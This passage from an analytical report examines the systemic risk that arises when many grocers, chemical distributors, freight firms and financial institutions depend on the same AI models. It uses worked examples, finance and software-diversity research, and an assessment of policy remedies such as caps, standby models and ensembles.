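The closest AI case began on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

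Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, according to Birchall's *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (2026). Technology and security companies, some of which had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in software, reacted most visibly. Within two days, more than a hundred executives had signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). No effect on supply chains, such as a late delivery or a missed order, appears to be on record.

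That is weak evidence of resilience, because Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier and hardly anyone had had time to depend on them. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged substantial harm to businesses unlikely because most had not yet built the models into their products and services. Anthropic's other models also kept running, so a planning agent that used an older Claude model would not have been affected.

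Withdrawing a model that firms had used for a year would be a harder test. Forrester advises companies to list every process that depends on a single model and to test a replacement in advance. It also warns that a company can lose access to a model it uses only through a software vendor's product. If thousands of planning agents switched to the same second-choice model at the same time, they might all shift their orders at once, as they could after a model update, even if firms had tested the replacement.

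Another withdrawal is possible. As of October 2026, the government had not published its framework for advanced AI models, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers.

### How the sectors differ

The stock levels in this table are rough orders of magnitude, because they vary a great deal between products and firms.

| | Food | Chemicals | Logistics |
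|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | A few days for fresh food, weeks for tins | Days for some gases, weeks for many bulk products | None, because nobody can store transport |
| Perishability | High for fresh food, low for tins | Mostly low | Total, since an empty trip is lost for good |
| Substitutes | Other shops, brands and foods | Few for specialised products, and rivals often cluster in one region | Other carriers and routes, usually at a higher price |
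| Continuous processes | Some, such as dairies and poultry farms | Many, and restarts can take weeks | Few |
| Hazards of overstocking | Waste | Fire, explosion or leaks | Blocked ports and yards |
| Planning tasks given to AI | Forecasting, reordering, placing stock | Almost none on public record | Pricing, finding carriers, predicting arrivals |

In most sectors, ordering too much wastes money but is safer than ordering too little. With chemicals it can be dangerous, because large stocks of some can explode. In 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser, exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. That disaster came from an abandoned cargo and involved no planning model, but well-run sites limit how much they store because of the same danger. If a shared forecast is too high, a plant whose tanks are full has to slow down or stop, and it may be slow to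 restart when orders return.

### Three shared errors, worked through

The following scenarios use invented numbers.

Fifty grocers that plan with the same model normally sell 5,000 pallets of salad a day between them. The model fails to predict a week-long heatwave, during which customers want 6,000 pallets a day. The grocers notice after two days. Growers can then send 5,250 pallets a day, and imports take four more days to fill the gap.

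If the grocers start with one day's stock, or 5,000 pallets, it falls by 1,000 on each of the first two days and by 750 on each of the next four. It reaches zero just as the imports arrive, so no customer goes without. If they start with half a day's stock, they run short from the third day to the sixth and lose 2,500 pallets of sales, or 6% of the week's demand. Either way, the disruption ends within a week. The outcome depends mainly on how much stock the grocers kept after better forecasts let them trim it. Grocers hold several weeks' stock of tins, so the same error would use up only a few days' worth.

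A region's farms need a million tonnes of fertiliser within six weeks in spring. Ten distributors of equal size use the same model, whose forecast is 10% too low, so they order 900,000 tonnes over the winter, and the producers sell the rest abroad. The distributors also hold reserves of 5% of their forecasts, 45,000 tonnes in total. Once the season starts, the producers can supply another 6,000 tonnes, but new imports would arrive too late, so farms end up 49,000 tonnes short.

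If only some of the distributors use the model, farmers can buy from the others, whose reserves are intact. In this example, the region runs short only if six or more of the ten distributors share the error.

The harm from a fertiliser shortage depends on how it is spread across farms. Suppose a field with no fertiliser yields half as much as one with the full dose, and each extra tonne adds less than the one before (a quadratic curve that peaks at the full dose). The harvest then falls by about 0.1% if every farm gets 4.9% less fertiliser, but by about 2.5%, some twenty times as much, if 4.9% of farms get none. Rationing would therefore protect the harvest much better than letting early buyers take their full dose and leaving late buyers with nothing.

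In a hypothetical example, a northern and a southern region each have 5,500 lorries and 5,000 loads to move a day, and each lorry moves one load a day. A faulty update makes a shared AI model overestimate demand in the south, so freight firms send 1,000 northern lorries there. The north can now move only 4,500 loads a day. The firms notice the error at the end of the first day, and the lorries spend the second day driving back. By then 1,000 loads are waiting in the north, and its 500 spare lorries take two more days to clear them.

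If only 40% of the firms had used the model and 400 lorries had gone south, the north would still have had 5,100 lorries for 5,000 loads, and there would have been no delay. But the example assumes the lorries can come back within a day. A ship sent to the wrong ocean takes weeks to return, and a two-day delay can ruin a lorry-load of fresh fish.

### Where premise 4 is most plausible

Premise 4 looks weakest for tinned and dry food and for ordinary road freight, where stocks or spare lorries can cover a moderate error for long enough to correct it. Fresh food is more exposed, but errors become obvious within days and most shoppers have other shops nearby. The serious harm would fall on places with only one grocer or on shops with only one wholesaler, and it would spread further if a fault hit most of the big supermarkets in the same week.

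The premise is most plausible for products such as carbon dioxide, which come from a few plants that are slow to restart and of which users store only a few days' supply. Seasonal products such as fertiliser are also at risk, because a correction that arrives after planting is too late. Many specialised chemicals and parts probably belong in the same group, since losing them could, in the worst cases, set off the kind of amplification found in the network simulations.

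Companies have gone furthest with AI planning in food retail and freight, where premise 4 is mostly weak. There is hardly any public evidence of it in chemicals, where premise 4 is strongest. This mismatch is a problem for the overall argument, but AI planning errors could still affect chemical companies that don't use AI. If fertiliser distributors relied on a common model, its error would reach the producers as ordinary-looking orders.

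How long an error lasts may matter more than which sector it affects. The chip shortage, which had the largest estimated loss of any shortage on the list, involved no outage. Maersk's staff knew within hours that they had to work by hand, while the carmakers kept believing their forecasts for months. A shared model that misjudged a weekend's salad sales would do limited damage. Stocks and spare capacity would be much less likely to absorb the error if the model misjudged next year's demand while firms were deciding which plants to keep open.

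## Why firms acting alone may not reduce the risk: lessons from finance and insurance

Premise 5 is that firms acting alone will not fix the problem. A grocer can choose its AI model sensibly and still add to the risk, because most of the harm from failing in the same week as its rivals falls on other people. Economists were studying this incentive problem in banking well before foundation models existed.

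### Two grocers and two models

Suppose two grocers can each plan with model A, which fails 4% of the time, or model B, which fails 5% of the time. The models fail independently, and each failure costs a grocer one unit of profit. If both grocers use A, they fail together 4% of the time. If one uses A and the other uses B, they fail together 4% × 5% = 0.2% of the time.

When both grocers fail, shoppers have nowhere else to go. Let S be the cost of a joint failure to shoppers and everyone else. The total expected losses are

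both use A: 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04S = 0.08 + 0.04S

one uses A, one uses B: 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.002S = 0.09 + 0.002S.

Splitting raises the grocers' own losses by 0.01 and cuts everyone else's by 0.038S, so it reduces total losses when S exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.038, or about 0.26.

| | Both use A | One uses A, one uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Grocers' own losses | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Total loss if S = 1 | 0.12 | 0.092 |
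| Total loss if S = 10 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

But the grocer that takes B loses 0.05 instead of 0.04, and nobody pays it for the difference. Each grocer prefers A whatever its rival does, so both use A. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms also settle on a shared algorithm, but they end up worse off. Here only the shoppers are worse off, so even an agreement between the two grocers wouldn't help.

The assumption that A and B fail independently favours splitting. In the quiz market described earlier, errors had a correlation of 0.40 between model families. If the failures of A and B had the same correlation, the grocers would still fail together 1.9% of the time after splitting, and S would have to exceed 0.48. That is still less than half a week's profit on one product, and shoppers could easily lose that much if both shops ran out.

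### When being different pays

The grocer that uses B will sometimes have stock when its rival has none. This happens when A fails and B works, in 4% × 95% = 3.8% of weeks. If the grocer earns an extra g in such a week, switching to B gains it 0.038g and costs it 0.01, so it should switch once g exceeds 0.26. At its normal margin, that means selling about 26% more tinned tomatoes than usual in those weeks.

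This threshold matches the one for S because splitting prevents a joint failure exactly when B works and A doesn't. If the grocer could earn as much from the extra sales as everyone else would have lost, the best choice for the grocer would also be the best choice for society. It will usually earn less, because shoppers who find food on the shelf gain more than the grocer's margin on it.

Competition could lead fifty grocers to use a mixture of models. Suppose each grocer's customers are worth 1, and a quarter of those who find empty shelves go to a grocer that uses the other model and still has stock. About 18 of the fifty grocers would then choose model B. If more did, they would be sharing the stranded customers among too many shops. If only one in twenty of the customers who found empty shelves went elsewhere, about seven grocers would choose B.

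These numbers assume that the grocers using B have enough spare stock to sell and that customers return to their usual shop afterwards, though some may not. Let h be the extra loss to a grocer that runs out when its rival doesn't, such as from customers who never come back. In the two-grocer case, this happens to the user of B 5% × 96% = 4.8% of the time, so a grocer gains by switching to B only if 0.038g is more than 0.01 + 0.048h. If one shop's gain equals the other's loss (g = h), switching can't produce a gain, however large g is.

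Managers have a similar reason to choose what everyone else uses. When shelves are empty, a supply-chain director who uses the common model can point out that every other grocer ran short too, an excuse that isn't available to one who picked an unusual model. Directors also can't easily find out whether model B fails at different times from model A, because a grocer's records show only how often its own model fails.

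### Safer banks, riskier banking

*Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that banks can make joint failures more likely by reducing their own risks, because banks that spread their money across the same assets become more alike.

Suppose there are two kinds of loan. Each loses between 0 and 10% of its value in a year, with every amount equally likely, and the two losses are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 9% of its money. If two banks each hold a different kind of loan, each fails in 10% of years, and both fail in 1%. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two kinds, both banks fail whenever the two losses average more than 9%, which happens in 2% of years. Each bank is then one-fifth as likely to fail, but joint failures are twice as common.

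Wagner concludes that full diversification is undesirable when joint failures harm others, and that banks left to themselves diversify too much. In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems*, Haldane and May (2011) compare banks with species in an ecosystem and argue that when all banks do the same thing, each may be safer while the whole system becomes more likely to collapse. In *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) conclude that if the harm grows faster than the number of failed banks, a regulator should want banks to diversify in different ways, even if that makes some of them more likely to fail individually.

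The closest equivalent in planning is the ensemble of forecasts described earlier, which improves each grocer's forecast but leaves all the grocers with the same error. The comparison fits less well for grocers that buy the best single model, because being alike doesn't make them safer.

Nagaraj and Lee find a related problem for AI agents in finance. In their model of cyberattacks that spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention. The shortfall grows with the harm that one firm's failure would cause the others.

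### AI in today's financial markets

A European Central Bank paper on AI and financial stability, published on November 18, 2026, found that banks and asset managers could face shared risks from the same AI technology even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper recommends supervising the most important AI providers more closely and collecting more information about how firms use AI. It draws on surveys, evidence from banks and funds, and recent research to identify this exposure, but it doesn't document a failure.

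*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) uses data on 809 American financial institutions to test whether a bank's profits are higher when banks of similar size mention generative AI in their official filings. Kikuchi concludes that banks are becoming "algorithmically coupled". But banks learning from one another could explain such a link, and it doesn't show that their AI systems make the same decisions.

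*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with simulations, asking seven AI models how they would trade in 64 situations. The researchers removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the true value, then measured how closely the rest of the models' choices agreed. More capable pairs of models agreed more, while sharing a provider made no detectable difference. Averaging over such models would remove at most about half of one model's variance, however many models were averaged. These estimates are rough because seven models make only 21 pairs.

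The team then put copies of one model into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The effect reversed when every AI trader read the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the AI traders to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures how easily they are misled. Since each market used only one model, the test can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better.

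If planning models behave the same way, firms will have little reason to diversify. Agreement among models is harmless or even helpful while the shared information is right, so a firm might see only the benefits for years. Ross and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because each firm wants the most capable model, but everyone would be better off if firms used a wider variety of models.

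However, AI agents may follow the crowd less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment first run with finance professionals and found that AI agents herded less than the professionals had (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*). Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations in which language models were less coordinated than agents trained by trial and error, but less predictable.

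### What kept automated investors from selling together

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage 5% of a stock market for private clients. Each agent forms views on twenty large American companies and trades on those views. Many agents also follow an automatic rule that sells shares when prices become too volatile or the client has lost too much. The table shows how various measures changed the market-wide price falls that the agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

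| Measure | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No detectable change |
| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on the agents' total trading when it surges | −35% |
| Selling rules with different settings | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

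Using more providers did not help because the agents' views mostly moved money from one company's shares to another's. The market as a whole fell when the automatic rules made many agents sell at once. With identical views, agents that acted immediately caused falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that reviewed each client monthly, on staggered dates.

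Having more providers helped when a single provider's model went wrong. In one test, a model became too pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when its provider served 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% when that provider was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, the number of providers made almost no difference.

Kohli also concludes that model diversity reduces crowding into individual companies' shares, but adding providers reduced it by only about 5% when agents acted on strong views and had no detectable effect otherwise. Much more personalised views reduced crowding by 10–15%. Similarly, in the freight simulation, mixing vendors did little to spread shippers across carriers.

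Supply chains have a rule similar to the selling rule. Under the textbook formula for safety stock, a grocer holds more stock when its forecast errors grow. If a heatwave makes sales erratic everywhere, fifty grocers with the same settings will all order extra stock in the same week, whichever AI models they use. Using different settings or spreading orders over several weeks might reduce the jump in orders.

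The finding that extra providers don't prevent market-wide falls may not apply to order quantities. An agent that favours one company's shares usually sells another's to buy them. But a forecast that is too high can make every grocer order more of a product without ordering less of anything else. Using different models could therefore reduce the error in total orders, as long as the models made different mistakes.

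The simulation doesn't show that any firm would gain by being the first to adopt the measures that worked. Those measures had no measurable cost to clients, but the simulation applied each one to all the agents at once. If only one firm's agents sold slowly in a falling market, its clients might get worse prices than everyone else's.

The agents in this simulation were simple programs, not language models. The assumed correlation between providers comes from Ross and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence that AI models behave alike.

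### Would insurers charge for the risk?

An insurer that covers many grocers has a reason to care about joint failures because it would have to pay all the claims at once. Suppose fifty grocers each have a 4% chance per year of a planning failure that costs £1 million. The insurer expects to pay £2 million a year, whether or not they share a model. To cover all claims in at least 99.5% of years, it needs about £6 million if the failures are independent, but £50 million if every grocer uses model A and their failures always coincide.

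If every pound the insurer holds in reserve beyond the expected claims costs it 10p a year, it has to charge each grocer about £48,000 in the independent case and £136,000 in the shared case. Suppose one grocer switches from model A to B, which fails 5% of the time. Expected claims rise by £10,000, but the insurer can hold £1 million less, which saves it about £100,000. It could pass on some of that saving as a discount, which would give the grocer a reason to choose the less reliable model.

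An insurer can offer the discount only if it knows which model each grocer uses and covers enough grocers for the overlap to matter. If fifty insurers each cover one grocer, none of them gains by asking which model its grocer uses. The problem then passes to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Even a well-informed insurer would charge only for the claims it expects to pay, which don't include the losses of shoppers who find empty shelves.

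Insurers have begun to describe the problem. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The report distinguishes concentration risk, which comes from depending on the same provider, from correlation risk, which comes from different systems making similar mistakes. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) says the report warns that insurance claims could cluster even if the insured firms operate in different markets. The report doesn't estimate how often this would happen or what it would cost. It is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives.

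In a white paper, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across many industries and countries, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Such losses are hard to estimate with existing methods because a flawed model, unlike a storm, isn't confined to one place. In another report, Lockton Re and Armilla advise insurers to check how far their customers depend on the same models, according to Asia Insurance Review. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) describes a similar warning from the broker Aon about failures at major technology providers.

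All these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Zurich sells insurance, the brokers are paid to arrange it, and Armilla specialises in cover for AI. Their warnings may still be right, but they risk little by publishing them. Higher premiums for firms that rely on a popular model would be better evidence of the risk, because an insurer that overcharged would lose customers. No insurer appears to have announced such a surcharge for planning models.

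Many planning errors may not be insured. Cyber policies generally cover attacks and outages, but when a model is running normally and orders too much stock, the error looks more like an ordinary business mistake. If insurers find the risk too hard to price, they may exclude it, and firms would get no discount for using a different model from everyone else.

### Suppliers and software companies

A cannery may be better placed than an insurer to make grocers pay for correlated orders. It can see their orders rising and falling together, which costs it money, even though it can't see which AI models they use. It could charge more in weeks when everyone orders heavily, or offer a discount to grocers that commit to quantities in advance. A large grocer might refuse the surcharge, especially if the cannery depends on that grocer's business.

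A software company with many customers also has a reason to prevent joint failures, since it could lose every customer after one bad update. It can first test an update on a few firms at little cost. But CrowdStrike had the same incentive and still released a faulty update.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

Financial losses can grow within hours because selling lowers prices, and lower prices can force other investors to sell. Kohli notes that before the crash of October 1987, investors held $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that triggered automatic sales as prices fell. A grocer that orders too many tinned tomatoes doesn't force its rivals to do the same, and weeks of stock give planners time to notice a mistake. The nearest equivalent in supply chains is a shortage that makes buyers inflate their orders, as chip buyers were said to do in 2021. Simulations of financial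 markets therefore probably exaggerate how quickly a planning error would grow.

In other ways, supply chains are less protected than finance. A central bank can create money and lend it to a sound bank within hours, but nobody can create carbon dioxide or fertiliser that way. Finance also has authorities that look at risks across many firms, such as the European Systemic Risk Board (2025), which has published a report from its scientific advisers on AI and systemic risk. Financial supervisors already collect data on trades, but no comparable body sees the orders of all grocers, distributors and freight firms. Competition law may also make rival firms wary of comparing their plans.

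Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for essential products with few suppliers, where a joint failure does the most harm to others and a firm with stock left can't sell much more than usual. It is less plausible for road freight, where a firm with spare lorries can raise its price the same day and keep the gain.

The prospect of a government rescue may further weaken firms' incentives to reduce the risk. In the carbon dioxide shortage of 2021, the British government paid to restart a plant because a whole industry was about to run out. A single meat packer that ran short through its own bad planning could not have expected such help. A firm that expects the government to step in during industry-wide shortages may therefore find it safer to use the same model as everyone else.

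## Whether requiring different models would help

If firms gain too little from using different models, a government could require them to. The simplest rule would make the firms in a sector buy from several AI companies. An inspector could check this from contracts and invoices, as long as each planning product disclosed whose model it runs on. But contracts don't show whether the models make different errors, which is what matters to suppliers.

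To check whether firms make different forecasting errors, an inspector would need each firm's past forecasts and the sales that followed. A year of weekly figures would be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 between two firms' errors from one of 0.1, but not to measure the correlation precisely. Most of the figures would also come from ordinary weeks, so they would provide little evidence about rare faults.

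### Fifty grocers and five vendors

Suppose the errors of any two grocers that use the same model have a correlation of ρ = 0.7. If all fifty grocers use one model, the effective number of independent decisions is

N_eff = 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.7) = 50 ÷ 35.3 = 1.4.

Now divide the grocers equally between five vendors. Each grocer shares a model with nine others, while the remaining forty use different models. If b is the correlation between users of different models,

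N_eff = 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.7 + 40 × b).

With b = 0.5, this is 50 ÷ 27.3, or 1.8. With b = 0.1, it is 50 ÷ 11.3, or 4.4. The table applies these figures to the earlier example, in which each grocer's typical error is 100 pallets and suppliers can provide 2,500 extra pallets.

| Vendors | b | N_eff | Typical error in total orders | Chance of passing the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1.4 | 4,201 | 28% |
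| Five | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3,695 | 25% |
| Fifty | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3,571 | 24% |
| Five | 0.1 | 4.4 | 2,377 | 15% |

The evidence supports the 0.5 case. In the studies described earlier, the correlation between different models ranged from 0.39 to 0.77. Some estimates that adjust for difficulty are close to 0.1, but the unadjusted figures are the ones that matter to suppliers. None of these estimates comes from demand forecasts, and b could be lower for grocers because each grocer's model uses different sales records.

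Using different vendors helps much more when the fault is in a single model. In the earlier example, a faulty update one week in 200 added 5,000 pallets to total orders. If five vendors each have a faulty update one week in 200, faulty weeks come five times as often. But each fault affects only ten grocers and adds 1,000 pallets, which suppliers can usually find. If the grocers' other errors are independent, the weekly chance of exceeding the margin falls from about 0.5% to under 0.1%.

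### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

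Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For instance, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero.

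Diversity did reduce failures in this experiment, although people sometimes cite it as proof that diversity is useless. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) looked at pairs with one program from each university. The two programs in a pair failed together 30 times as often as independent programs would have, but these joint failures were still 64 times rarer than failures of a single program.

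A second AI model would probably help much less. In the quiz market described earlier, a single agent was wrong about 30% of the time, and the errors of different model families had a correlation of 0.40. Two models with those figures would both be wrong 17% of the time, so adding the second would cut failures by less than half. The quiz probably overstates how alike AI models are, though.

### Different teams or different methods

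Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, studied what happens when teams deliberately use different methods. They showed that this makes joint failures less likely and could, in theory, make them rarer than if the programs failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result in terms of difficulty, meaning the chance that a program written by a given method fails on a given case. For methods A and B,

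chance that both fail = (average for A × average for B) + covariance of their difficulties.

The covariance is positive if the two methods find the same cases hard, and negative if each does well where the other does badly.

In the earlier promotion example, two forecasts that did badly in promotion weeks were both wrong 13% of the time. Suppose a different method has the reverse pattern and is wrong in 10% of promotion weeks and 50% of ordinary weeks. It is no more accurate overall, but pairing it with either original forecast reduces how often both are wrong to 5%.

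AI companies that train their models on largely the same text resemble the students who worked separately but had learned from similar textbooks. This suggests that a grocer would gain more from a different kind of forecast than from another company's language model. But a negative covariance is hard to achieve. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative only in a rather contrived experiment. They also warn that if the second method is much less accurate, the pair can do worse than two programs written by the better method.

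Safety rules have generally not required different software. In 2001, according to Littlewood and colleagues, civil aviation guidelines allowed companies to use different programs in place of some standard checks, but only if they could demonstrate the benefit. Airbus used different programs in its A320 family. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

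### What six requirements could prevent

| Requirement | Outage | Fault in one model | Error that most models share | Convergent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one model's share | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Hardly helps | Hardly helps if one supplier is clearly best |
| Second model on standby | Helps | Helps once someone notices | No | No |
| Non-AI forecast kept in use | Helps | Helps | May help | No |
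| Deliberate randomisation | No | No | No | Helps |
| Ensemble of several models | Helps | Dilutes the fault | Hardly helps | May make it worse |
| Training for low joint error | No | May help | Only with new data | Untested |

### A cap on one model's share

Hedden and Raghavan quote a proposal to make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. A similar rule for supply chains could bar any model from determining more than 20% of grocery orders. The limit would have to be based on order volume, because a cap on the number of firms would count a national chain and a village shop equally. For an essential input such as carbon dioxide, capping the share of production capacity that depends on one model would make more sense.

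The main drawback is lower accuracy, because once the best model reaches its cap, the next grocer has to choose another. In the five-vendor example with b = 0.5, if the other four models' typical errors were 17% larger than the favourite's, total orders would swing as much as if everyone had used the favourite. With b = 0.1, the other models' errors could be nearly twice as large before the benefit disappeared. Five models are also harder to inspect than one. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to detect if every firm uses the same algorithm.

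A sector could technically comply by buying five products built on one foundation model. Even products from different developers may be nearly identical, like the two models in Kim and colleagues' study that almost always gave the same wrong answer. A large grocer could also buy a second model and use it only for unimportant products. The cap would do little about crowding, since mixing vendors barely reduced concentration in the freight simulation.

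### A second model on standby

A second vendor protects a firm against an outage even if both vendors' models make the same forecasting mistakes. Suppose each service is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the outages are independent, both services are down together for less than one hour a year. But if the first model keeps running and gives wrong answers, the second vendor doesn't help until someone notices.

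The standby vendor also needs enough computing capacity to take on the extra customers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). If a major American vendor failed and thousands of firms turned to the same alternative, some might be turned away.

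Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a firm or its software supplier can run a copy on its own computers or in rented space at any suitable data centre. The developer can't switch that copy off or change it through an update.

These models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they take to match scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. By Raschka's measure, a grocer that switched to Kimi would have a model about as capable as the best available in early September.

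That should be good enough for a standby. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of about 4.4 months on long tasks, but says that either kind of model can do tasks that take less than eight hours. Choosing an order quantity takes much less time than that. However, none of these sources tests demand planning. A firm would also still need to check its prompts, since wording that improves one model's orders can make another's worse.

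Running a standby model looks cheap. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), that model costs $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) it reads and $10 per million it writes, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If a grocer made 50,000 ordering decisions a week, and the model read 2,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each, a week on the standby would cost about $300, or several times that if the model reasoned at length before answering. Testing and staff time would probably cost far more, as would computers powerful enough to run the model in-house.

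A firm could comply on paper by signing a contract with a second vendor and never using its model to place an order. The two models might also run in the same data centre or depend on the same planning software, so one outage could stop both. A future ban on open-weight models could make a standby model of that kind illegal to use, though Mozilla notes that Washington debated such a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

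### A non-AI forecast kept in use

An older program that forecasts from a grocer's own past sales is closer to what Littlewood and Miller had in mind than a second language model. It keeps working if every AI service fails. It doesn't use weather reports or news, so it ignores false reports and alarming stories, but it also misses real heatwaves. Its errors won't be independent of the AI's, since both can fail to predict a sudden change in demand.

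Keeping the older forecast may reduce accuracy only slightly if the grocer averages it with the AI forecast. Suppose the AI forecast has a typical error of 100 pallets, the older one 130, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average then has a typical error of about 100 pallets, the same as the AI forecast alone.

Suppliers could still benefit. If two grocers' AI errors have a correlation of 0.7, and all other correlations between their errors are 0.3, the typical error in total orders falls from 4,201 pallets to about 3,560. That is slightly better than splitting the grocers between five vendors in the 0.5 case. These correlations are invented, so researchers would need to measure the real ones before anyone relied on the result.

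A firm could instead use the older forecast only as a check. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. A grocer has no equivalent of a red signal because it must order something. If its forecasts disagreed, a buyer would have to investigate or fall back on a default such as last week's order. The firm would also have to keep staff who understood the old program.

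A firm could easily meet the requirement only on paper. It could run the old program and ignore it, or set the alarm to sound only when the two forecasts differed by half. It could also feed the AI's forecast into the old program, so that the two forecasts would agree.

### Deliberate randomisation

Randomisation works well for choosing a supplier. Suppose five canneries offer nearly the same deal, and each can fill 10.5 average orders. If all fifty grocers choose the same cannery, 79% of their orders go unfilled at first. If each grocer picks a cannery at random, the share falls to about 9%. Some orders still go unfilled because random choices rarely spread evenly across the canneries. If the grocers choose only among canneries whose prices are within 1% of the cheapest, they pay at most 1% more than the lowest price.

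Adding randomness to the models does more harm than good for forecasts. Begin and colleagues varied the temperature setting, which controls randomness, across the agents in their quiz market. This reduced the correlation between errors from 0.60 to 0.45 but also reduced accuracy by 4.4%. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

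A lower correlation doesn't necessarily help suppliers, however. If each of the fifty grocers with ρ = 0.7 added enough random noise to its orders to lower ρ to 0.5, N_eff would rise from 1.4 to 2.0. But each grocer's typical error would grow from 100 pallets to 118, and the typical error in total orders would rise slightly, from 4,201 to 4,225. A rule that set a maximum ρ or a minimum N_eff would therefore reward firms for making their forecasts worse. It would be better to limit the error in total orders directly.

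An outsider can't tell from one order whether a firm chose its supplier at random. Software could also randomise without spreading orders. If a vendor gave every customer the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, grocers with the same list of canneries would all pick the same cannery.

### Ensembles

If a grocer averages the forecasts of five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, its typical error falls from 100 pallets to 77. If all fifty grocers do this, the typical error in total orders is about 3,700 pallets, the same as when each vendor serves ten grocers. For order quantities, averaging is therefore better than a cap, because it helps suppliers just as much and also improves each grocer's own forecasts, which gives firms a reason to comply.

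Running five models adds fees and maintenance work. Using the median forecast instead of the average would also keep one wildly wrong model from distorting the order. But a shared ensemble would not stop too many grocers from turning to the same cannery.

A firm could evade the rule by giving one model nearly all the weight, or by averaging five versions of the same model.

### Training for low joint error

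AI developers could also try to train models in ways that prevent shared mistakes. Cohen and colleagues study this mathematically for models that answer yes-or-no questions. Their measure is the chance that several individually accurate models all get the same case wrong.

The simplest method is to train each model on separate data. If a model trained this way has a 10% chance of getting a given case wrong, two have a 1% chance of both getting it wrong. However, five models that are each as accurate as the original need five times as much data. If the amount of data is fixed, each model learns from less and may be less accurate. Cohen and colleagues argue that this can be worthwhile when joint failure would be catastrophic.

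When the records contain no port closures, only more data will help, and it may take a lot. If a closure occurs in one week out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 weeks has a 37% chance of containing none. With 5,000 weeks, the chance falls to 0.7%. Real records are less helpful than random samples, since fifty grocers' records of the same 1,000 weeks would all miss the same closures.

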